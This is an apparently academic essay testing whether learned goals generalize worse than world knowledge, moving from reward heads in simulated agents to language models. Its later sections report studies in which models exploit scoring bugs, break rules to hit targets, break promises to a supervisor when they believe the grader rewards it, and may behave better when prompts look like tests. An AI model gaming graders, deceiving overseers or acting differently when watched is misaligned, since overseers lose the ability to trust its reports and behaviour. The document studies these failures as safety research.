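Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five factors:

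p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is what the agent observes, and the other symbols have their usual meanings. A shift is a change in at least one of the five factors. The state factor p(s) matters only at the start of an episode, because earlier steps determine the state after that. The action factor includes changes in how a computer runs the policy, such as coarser rounding of its numbers, but not changes from learning.

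The next table applies the five factors to the corridor, for a reward head that reads the state after each move.

| What changes | Example | What probably fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The coin starts on square 0 | Either part, depending on the training data |
| Observation | The lighting is dim | The encoder, and through it either part |
| Policy implementation | Rounding changes some of the agent's moves | Neither part, unless the agent ends up somewhere unfamiliar |
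| Transition | The controls for left and right swap | The dynamics model |
| Reward | The coin pays nothing | The reward head |

A researcher could therefore make either part fail first by choosing the shift. Which part fails also depends on the reward head's design. If the head predicts reward from the action and the state before the move, swapping the controls breaks it too, because choosing "right" on square 9 no longer leads to the coin.

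Wibowo and colleagues found that whole agents are just as sensitive to the choice of shift. In published results for a simulated running robot, adding random noise to the observations reduced a PPO agent's reward by 84%. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to the actions, which they count as a transition shift, reduced it by 34%. In their own grid world, where agents kept learning after each change, one method recovered best from moving obstacles, the change that harmed PPO most. These experiments did not measure the agents' parts separately, but they are a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one kind of shift.

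Their definition of shift is also narrower than the usual one. A planner that tries moves the expert never made may get bad predictions, but if the environment's rules and starting states haven't changed, they would call this a coverage problem, not a shift.

A test is fair only if the right answer in training is still right at test. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a benchmark should have one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment, and should give the agent the information that policy needs. Moving the coin meets this condition, since "walk to the coin" is always best and the coin is visible. Secretly changing the friction violates it, because the best action depends on something the agent cannot see. For separate parts, the equivalent condition is that the transition and reward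 rules stay the same throughout, and each part's inputs include everything its rule depends on. Only the initial-state, observation and policy-implementation shifts in the table can meet this condition.

### Matching the amount of supervision

The five designs that follow are new proposals, not published experiments, although some of them adapt published methods. The simplest one gives the dynamics model as little to learn from as the reward head has:

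1. Train an encoder on varied data and freeze it.
2. Train the reward head on all the available rewards, and measure its error on new recordings of familiar situations.
3. Retrain the dynamics model on smaller and smaller samples of the data until its error, relative to the spread of its target, matches the reward head's.
4. Test both parts on the same shifted situations.

Suppose the reward head leaves 20% of the variation in reward unexplained in familiar situations, and a dynamics model trained on a fiftieth of the data leaves 20% of the variation in the next state unexplained. If both figures rise to about 60% under the shift, the reward head's earlier disadvantage came from the amount of data, which would count against the thesis. If the reward head's figure rose to 60% and the dynamics model's only to 30%, the result would be consistent with the thesis, though coverage could still explain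 the difference.

One could also leave the dynamics data alone and enrich the reward data, but most ways to do this change what the reward model learns to predict, as DreamSmooth does by spreading rewards over time. Reweighting the examples is safer. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a text-based household game with rare successes, multiplying the loss on each success by the ratio of failures to successes, up to a limit of 50. This keeps the reward head from predicting the average every time. But it adds no new successes, so the dynamics model still needs the smaller sample.

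Researchers should score the reward head on states that actually occurred, not on states the dynamics model predicted. In a robot block-pushing task, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measured how well the model predicted its own learned reward when given the actions the robot took. The error grew from 7% of the reward's within-episode spread one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead. Most of that growth presumably comes from the dynamics model. The paper also includes 20 untrained reward heads for comparison, an easy way to check that a trained head has learned anything.

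### The goal-neutral control head

One test adds a control head beside the reward head. The control head has the same size and loss and reads the same hidden state, but it predicts a number unrelated to the task. Murphy uses "cumulant" for any scalar that an agent might learn to predict in place of reward, such as whether a loud bang just occurred.

In the corridor, the coin is at the right-hand wall and a bell is at the left-hand wall. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10. Touching the bell makes a sound, which the researchers record as a 10 in a separate column. Touching either one ends the attempt. An agent that starts on square 5 and moves at random reaches both equally often, so the two heads get the same number of positive examples. At test, the coin and the bell trade places. A head that has learned to predict from the end of the corridor instead of the object will be wrong by 10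 at both ends.

The two heads' errors are in the same units, so they can be compared directly, unlike errors measured in squares and in rewards. If both heads fail equally, the reward head's failure is not evidence about goals. Coins may be harder to see than bells, so the researchers can repeat the experiment with the bell as the rewarded object. If the failure stays with the coin in both runs, it is due to the coin rather than the reward.

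The thesis has a difficulty beyond this example, because the network receives two columns of numbers and nothing marks either as reward. With random movement and identical losses, the two heads should do equally well on average whether or not the thesis is true. A systematic difference must have another source. The agent may use reward to choose its actions, so that its data contain many walks to the coin and few to the bell, but that is a difference in coverage. The things designers reward may also be more complicated than the things they ignore. As a claim about predictors, the thesis seems to depend mostly on this second possibility, which a coin and a bell of equal complexity can't test.

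A better test would compare how well predictors generalize for the rewards of many real tasks and for randomly chosen events that occur equally often in the same recordings. The dataset in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* would suit this well. It has 65,600 recordings of 210 control tasks, with an action and a reward for every step, and working simulators that could be used to define other events, such as a joint passing a certain angle. If real rewards generalized no worse than the matched events, the thesis would lose its main explanation for why reward heads fail.

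Language researchers have used similar controls for probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal features. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on the random one. Critics have found two problems with such controls that also matter here:

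- *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a random task just memorizes, and guesses the commonest label for any new word. A control head trained on random numbers would likewise be bound to fail in new situations, and the reward head would look good beside it. The bell avoids this because it follows a rule.
- *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized network, so it depends on the features as well as the probe. The encoder must therefore represent the bell about as well as the coin.

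Shuffled labels can still serve as a lower limit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles which cases succeeded but keeps the success rate at each position in a text the same, so the control is exactly as sparse as the real task.

Existing agents that predict extra quantities don't provide a matched control. In *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020), the additional reward functions had the same range as the real one but were much less sparse. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) uses value heads for randomly drawn reward functions to keep an agent's features from collapsing when real rewards are rare. A random function assigns a number to every state, so these heads also get a much denser signal than a sparse reward would give.

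### Equalizing coverage

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, varied a dynamics model's coverage while holding the rest of the agent fixed. They took TD-MPC2 agents for two robot tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg, and froze every part except the dynamics model. They then trained that model further on 100,000 steps from one of three sources: an even grid over the workspace, expert demonstrations, or expert demonstrations with random noise in the actions. Their main measure was

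AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is how much a small change in the action really alters what follows, and Δ̂ is how much the model predicts it will.

Noisy demonstrations improved this measure over plain ones by about 16% for pushing and 48% for the peg, while errors in the predicted states were similar. The even grid did worst on both measures, probably because 100,000 steps were too few to cover the whole workspace. These figures come from only two tasks and 50 test recordings, but they are a reason not to treat equal coverage as an even spread over everything.

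To test the thesis, researchers could sort the recorded states into those within a few steps of a reward and those close to some other object that is equally complicated to handle. They could measure how well the data cover each group with Nam and colleagues' method, which estimates how densely the training data fill the joint space of states and actions and calculates the share of test points above a low density threshold. They would add noisy demonstrations to the worse-covered group, and remove data from the other, until the two groups' coverage scores matched. They would then retrain both heads on the frozen encoder and move the objects. If the reward head lost no more accuracy than the dynamics model, that would count against the thesis.

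The experiment has to keep the number of rewards fixed, because adding more would also make rewards less scarce. Near misses are useful here because they add data from around a reward without adding a reward. *World-VLA-Loop* calls near-success recordings indispensable for training its video model.

Some evidence already suggests that better coverage reduces such failures. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally reduced all three of the paper's warning signs of bad prediction and made the predicted videos more accurate. That result is about video, and a reward head might respond differently.

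### Breaking one correlation at a time

The correlation between the coin and the wall matters only for reward. A similar correlation for dynamics could use a patch of ice, visible as a blue tile, from which each step moves the agent two squares instead of one. If the ice is always on square 3 in training, the dynamics model can learn to predict the long steps from either the blue tile or square 3. The reward predictor and the dynamics model could then each fit the training data using either a visible object or a position.

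Researchers would make four datasets. In the first, the coin and the ice never move. In the second, the coin moves in 2% of levels, the share that greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In the third, the ice moves in 2% of levels, and in the fourth, both do. The agent may cross the ice several times in an attempt but touches the coin only once, so the researchers should also equalize the number of steps on which the right and wrong rules disagree. Both objects would move during testing.

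The thesis implies that the reward head needs more of these steps than the dynamics model to learn the right rule. If the same number of steps repaired both equally well, that would count against the thesis. No published experiment makes this comparison, but Langosco and colleagues provide half of it. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Enlarging the region improved the agent's performance in tests where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

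Several pairs of cues are necessary, because with only one pair, a network's existing preference for one cue could be mistaken for an effect of reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it preferred colour to shape. Other maze agents have preferred shape to colour.

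Reward predictors are also harder to correct in practice than dynamics models. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training on "distinguishing" levels, in which the true goal and a proxy call for different behavior. Its method depends on the designers being able to train on such levels and on the reward being reliable there. The next observation automatically corrects a dynamics model when the ice moves, but correcting a reward predictor when the coin moves requires the designers to have written a reward function that still gives the right answer.

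### How many objectives fit the training data

Another way to test whether the data leave a goal open is to look for several reward functions that fit the data equally well. The follow-up study *CoinRun* did this with an algorithm called ACE. The agent first learned which situations brought reward in ordinary levels, where the coin was at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing the old and new images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

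The researchers tested two ways of using the two candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent maximized their average. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right candidate, which supplied one bit of information. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
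|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The training data were therefore compatible with both objectives, and one bit of information was enough to choose between them. This makes the standard agent's failure look more like missing information than a general weakness in learning goals. But the ACE agents, unlike the standard agent, had also seen unlabelled images from the new levels, which may explain part of their advantage. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard to check why it found these two candidate objectives and no others.

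Researchers could apply the same method to dynamics by searching for several models that fit the training data and counting how often they disagree in new levels. If these models disagreed as often as the candidate reward functions, the training data would determine goals at least as well as it determines facts about the world.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, training some agents in one stage and others in two. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between most of these objects, but a single score per object still correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

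Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. So when the data fit more than one goal, the network's own tendencies and its training history determine fairly consistently which one it learns. This fits one part of the thesis, that an agent can stay competent while pursuing an unintended goal. But these agents had no dynamics model, and such a model may resolve ambiguous data just as consistently, so the result doesn't show that learned goals generalize worse than world knowledge.

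### Comparing slopes as data and models grow

A method that works well now may simply be further along than one that works badly, so it helps to measure how fast each part improves. Errors often fall roughly as a power of the amount of data N:

error = c × N⁻ᵇ

Suppose that, under a shift, ten times as much data cuts the reward head's average error from 4 to 2 and the dynamics model's from 0.3 squares to 0.15. Both errors halve, so both parts have a slope b of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. Making the coin worth 100 instead of 10 multiplies c by ten and leaves b unchanged. Sparse rewards also affect only c if they arrive at a steady rate, because ten times as many steps then bring ten times as many rewards. Comparing slopes can therefore avoid the problem of units and much of the problem of scarcity. However, the two errors must be of the same type, because squaring an error doubles its slope.

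The thesis predicts a smaller slope for the reward head than for the dynamics model or a control head. An equal or steeper slope for the reward head would count against the thesis. The added data must include levels that separate the coin from the wall, because otherwise the reward head's error may never fall.

Existing measurements show how difficult this would be. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) tested five sizes of a TD-MPC2 agent on one simulated running task. The rollout error in the table is for predictions five steps ahead, mostly of the hidden state. Each quantity is divided by its normal spread.

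| Parameters | Reward error | Rollout error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.042 | 0.91 | 13.3 |
| 5 million | 0.028 | 0.30 | 26.1 |
| 19 million | 0.053 | 0.28 | 91.5 |
| 48 million | 0.031 | 0.36 | 43.9 |
| 317 million | 0.091 | 2.62 | 0.9 |

Neither the reward error nor the rollout error falls steadily with agent size. The reward error varies by a factor of three and the rollout error by a factor of nine, but this is weak evidence that the reward error is more stable, because the reward errors are in raw units and ranked the agents' returns poorly (ρ = −0.30). When Vakalis divided the reward and value errors by their normal spread too, the errors recovered the ranking. The largest agent collapsed only on this task and planned competently on four others. A usable estimate of how the errors change with size would need many tasks and several training runs at each size, all tested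 under a shift.

Researchers should vary model size separately from the amount of data, because a model that is too limited can stay wrong however much data it gets. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no outcomes, each of which is "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A model that can store only one rate per program has to average all eleven outcomes. It gets (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11, or 0.16, for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11, or 0.85, for B, so it always picks the worse program. The same model picks the better one if it learns only from success. More data would not change these averages, but a model with a separate rate for each outcome would choose correctly.

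## Whether the comparison carries over to language models

All these tests require that researchers can freeze, retrain and score the parts of an agent separately. A language model is usually a single network that merges some of these parts, and others exist only in the system that trained it. Comparing its knowledge with its goals therefore requires a different kind of measurement.

### Where the parts are

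Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. During post-training, developers adjust the same network with example answers and reinforcement learning until it behaves as an assistant.

If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the dynamics are trivial, because each action only adds its token to the end of the text. Pretraining resembles learning a dynamics model in a looser sense. To predict how a chemistry report continues, the network has to learn some chemistry. It also has to predict what the people in its texts want and how they act, so it learns about many goals as well as facts.

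| Part of a model-based agent | Closest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | What the network learned in pretraining | The same weights also produce the behaviour |
| Reward head | Reward model that scores answers in training | A separate network, usually absent at deployment |
| Value head | Critic that estimates the final score of an unfinished answer | Only some training methods use one, and only in training |
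| Policy | The network after post-training | It shares its weights with the knowledge |

Post-training changes the same weights that store a language model's knowledge, so researchers can't freeze its goals and retrain its knowledge, or the reverse. The reward model usually isn't used once the language model is deployed. Like the reward head of a frozen Dreamer agent, it could then fail completely without changing anything the language model writes.

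Knowledge of human values is also world knowledge. A reward model that has learned how people grade answers has learned facts about people. Comparing its errors with errors about chemistry therefore compares two kinds of world knowledge, rather than a learned goal with world knowledge.

### Reward models in unfamiliar text

Reward models can still show whether predictions of approval are unusually fragile. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds that can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same loss. An explicit reward model adds one linear layer, which reads the network's hidden representation of a prompt and a response and outputs a score. An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score for response y to prompt x is

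r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability that the trained model gives this response, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. In this case the reward model and the policy are one network.

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six small language models and measured how often each gave the better of two responses the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

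| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models trained on maths were nearly perfect on maths but no better than guessing on chat and code. Poor coverage in the training data is enough to explain this, without any weakness specific to learned objectives, because maths solutions contain little information about what makes a good chat answer. The results also depend on how the model computes its score. After training on chat, explicit reward models handled new wording better and implicit ones handled new subjects better, although both had learned from the same comparisons.

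Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular tokens. In a controlled test, they trained both implicit and explicit models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Both were meant to learn the same preference, so a general weakness in learning goals can't explain the difference.

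Other results are consistent with this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a generative critic, which uses the language model's ability to write, with a more conventional one. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on familiar data and over 50% lower on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems far from the training data. Since none of these studies measured factual predictions under the same shifts, they can't show that knowledge of what people approve of is more fragile than other knowledge.

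Razin and colleagues also tested ranking answers separately from producing them. They trained implicit reward models to recognize a closed route that visits every point of a graph exactly once. The models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never produced a correct route. This can happen because, under the formula with β = 1, a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to seven in a billion gains ln 7, or about 1.9 points of reward, but the model will still almost never write it. A model can therefore rank the right answer above a wrong one and still fail to give it, without having a wrong goal.

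### Asking one model to judge and to act

A language model doesn't have separate parts to compare, but researchers can compare two of its behaviours. They describe a situation and ask the model what someone should do, or what the users or designers would want. In a separate conversation, they put the model in that situation and record what it does. The model's answer and its action can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations.

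| Judgement | Action | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Knowledge and conduct both carried over | The model expects someone to grade it |
| Right | Wrong | Conduct failed where knowledge held | The model lacks the skill, or had less time to reason |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model may not know what is right | Its goals are also wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Conduct carried over further than knowledge | A habit, such as refusing, happened to fit |

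If the asymmetry thesis is right, models should more often judge correctly but act wrongly as situations become less familiar. Suppose a model judges correctly in 95% of familiar cases and acts correctly in 93%, but in unfamiliar cases judges correctly in 90% and acts correctly in 70%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 20, which would support the thesis. A gap of 20 points in both settings would not support it, because the fault would already be present in familiar situations.

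This test improves on comparing squares with rewards because both scores are percentages of correct choices in the same situations. The two tasks may still differ in difficulty. Picking the honest option from a list takes less skill than finishing a long project honestly.

### How often models act against their own judgement

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm would bring an advantage. In one, Dana works in hospital administration. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, and entering a figure below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently answered that Dana should enter 38 minutes. When the prompt cast the model as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

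Each scenario also has a twin without the pressure, so the effect of the pressure is

excess = (p_act − p_judge) − (p′_act − p′_judge)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the norm-breaking option, and the primes mark the twin. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson calculated this on 136 scenarios in which its actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgement. The rounded probabilities give (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06, and the exact figure is 0.054. About two thirds of the difference between acting and judging was therefore there without any pressure. One likely reason is that the model could reason before it judged but had to act at once, by replying with a single letter.

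Choosing scenarios by how the model acted in them can exaggerate the gap, so Reblitz-Richardson also compared five models on a wider set of 586 scenarios. For this comparison, the models gave their judgements, like their actions, as a single letter.

| Model | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
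| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained weights, but only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta post-trained, shows the gap. Tulu 3 already had no gap after the first stage of its post-training. How the models were post-trained determined whether they acted under pressure on what they had learned about right and wrong in pretraining. That counts against the gap being an unavoidable result of how knowledge and goals generalize. But the experiment tested the models under pressure, which is not the same as unfamiliarity, and it did not measure how close the scenarios were to either model's training data.

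In the two models whose actions differed from their judgements, reasoning about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap. In another set of scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. Reasoning can therefore make a model more obedient to stated rules without making it better at protecting people.

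*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison of parts in earlier agents. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a text grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and its values from its choices. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model took, given the estimated beliefs. For example, if the model believes a prize worth 1 is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, going left has a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

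Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model acted without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, the model's location was harder to read from its activations. The estimate was exactly right 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%, so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate estimate of its position. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, which is hard to explain by a goal of hitting walls.

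The value estimates are weak, though. They predicted 29.2% of the model's choices in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's own actions, so an action caused by confusion can look like a preference. They used one fixed grid, so the experiment doesn't show what happens under distribution shift.

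A similar gap appears in routine decisions about tools. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models' internal states can indicate whether they need a tool even when they choose wrongly whether to call one. So part of the gap in moral scenarios may be a general difficulty in using knowledge rather than one specific to values.

The evidence from autonomous agents looks more favourable to the thesis. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents broke rules to reach performance targets and afterwards correctly identified their own actions as unethical.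 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

These agents evidently had the relevant knowledge and didn't act on it. But if their training included coding tasks where cheating went unnoticed and earned reward, they learned to cheat in training, and we don't need a failure of generalization to explain why they still do. To support the thesis, researchers would have to show that the same models acted on their judgement in the situations they trained on.

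### Two attempts to train good behaviour

OpenAI published two studies in 2026 that test how far trained behaviour extends. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, released in March, compares three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose the aligned action in fictional dilemmas. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in reasoning, maths and coding, without any safety training, and ended up with similar general abilities.

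On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the version trained with aligned documents did best and the version trained with misaligned documents did worst. The difference was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In chat tests, these two versions scored similarly on all but two evaluations. The aligned-document version did better in a blackmail scenario but worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that test whether models cheat, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

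The study shows that this kind of training had narrow effects, but without a goal-neutral control it does not show that values spread less than facts do. Good values seemed not to generalize while abilities survived, but the bad values faded too, and the documents only taught the model to predict what fictional AI systems do. The study also did not track how far factual knowledge from the same number of documents would spread. A control could train the model on documents about an invented programming rule, then test whether it applies the rule in agentic work.

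In the other study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model's own conduct and got much broader effects. They wrote scenarios that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these scenarios and compared it with a model trained with the same computing power on the usual data alone. The model trained on the scenarios did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

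In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain but still a poor result. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on exposure to the conversations.

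Refusals explain some but not most of the gain. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On cases where neither model refused, it still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The smaller gain could mean that the model partly learned to behave well when a prompt looked like a test.

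This is good evidence against the strong form of the thesis, that training on good conduct produces only local habits. It doesn't show that goals generalize better than world knowledge, because the model's abilities also improved, by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on software engineering tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues also point out that very different evaluations may depend on a shared tendency, such as honesty, so a test can be closer to the training than its subject suggests.

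### Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader

Good conduct in a new domain could come from good values or from an accurate guess about what a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, offer a way to tell the difference. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Since the grader and the developers usually want the same thing, the method makes the model believe that they disagree:

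1. The researchers generate documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that imply the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer its opposite. A matching set of documents reverses the two preferences.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each copy uses the style.

If f is the style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

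grader gap = rate of f when (G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate of f when (G wants not-f, D wants f)

A positive gap means that the model's choices favor the grader. The opposing preference is necessary because a model whose only goal was to please users might otherwise treat whatever graders reward as what users like. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader.

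They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for the reasoning model o3. These checkpoints had no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

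| What the documents implied | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. A late checkpoint that kept its promises could therefore look honest in an evaluation and become dishonest once its beliefs about grading changed. This is some evidence against Turner's expectation that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce reward optimizers, although a model that gives up the task to keep a promise could also be honest. The documents described dilemmas much like the test. Both sets of documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general.

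This result gives the asymmetry thesis mixed support. The late checkpoint had apparently learned something other than what its developers intended, as we would expect if the thesis were true. But its tendency to follow the grader generalized very well, even to invented preferences about quotation marks. The problem was the objective it had learned, and an accurate reward predictor would have made that problem worse, because the model could have used it to work out more precisely what to do.

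The study also offers a possible explanation for why the effects of alignment midtraining faded. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state a belief they had learned from documents when asked directly but often failed to use it in tasks. After changes to the training recipe, models still seldom recalled the information in some settings. These beliefs were about facts, such as which coding style a grader prefers, so the midtraining effects may have faded because lessons from documents often fade, whether or not they concern values.

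### What carries over from simulated agents

Some of the reasons reward heads fail can also apply to language models. Feedback on conduct is sparse compared with the signal from pretraining. If two answers are 500 tokens each, a person's choice between them supplies at most one bit of information, while pretraining on the same text would give the network 1,000 tokens to predict. Post-training data can also fit more than one rule, such as being honest and being agreeable to a grader who can't check the facts. Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, because in both cases the intended and unintended behaviours earn the same reward in training.

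The case against transfer is that language models start from very different data. A CoinRun agent learns about coins only from levels that put them beside the wall. A language model's pretraining data includes honest people who were unpopular and flatterers who were wrong, so it distinguishes many things that the model's rewards do not. Developers can also state the goal in words. These differences could make intended goals easier to learn, as Millidge's argument about small reward models suggests. They also mean that we can't use a failing reward head in a simulated robot to estimate how often a language model will learn the wrong goal.

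The comparison offers only possible causes to test in language models, and the remedies may not carry over. Moving the coin in a few levels worked in CoinRun because agents that ran to the wall then earned less reward. Developers can do the same for many mistaken goals in language models, for example by adding cases where agreeable answers are wrong and grading them correctly. But they can't construct a training case where pleasing the grader earns less reward than doing what the grader rewards, so a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well however varied the training becomes.
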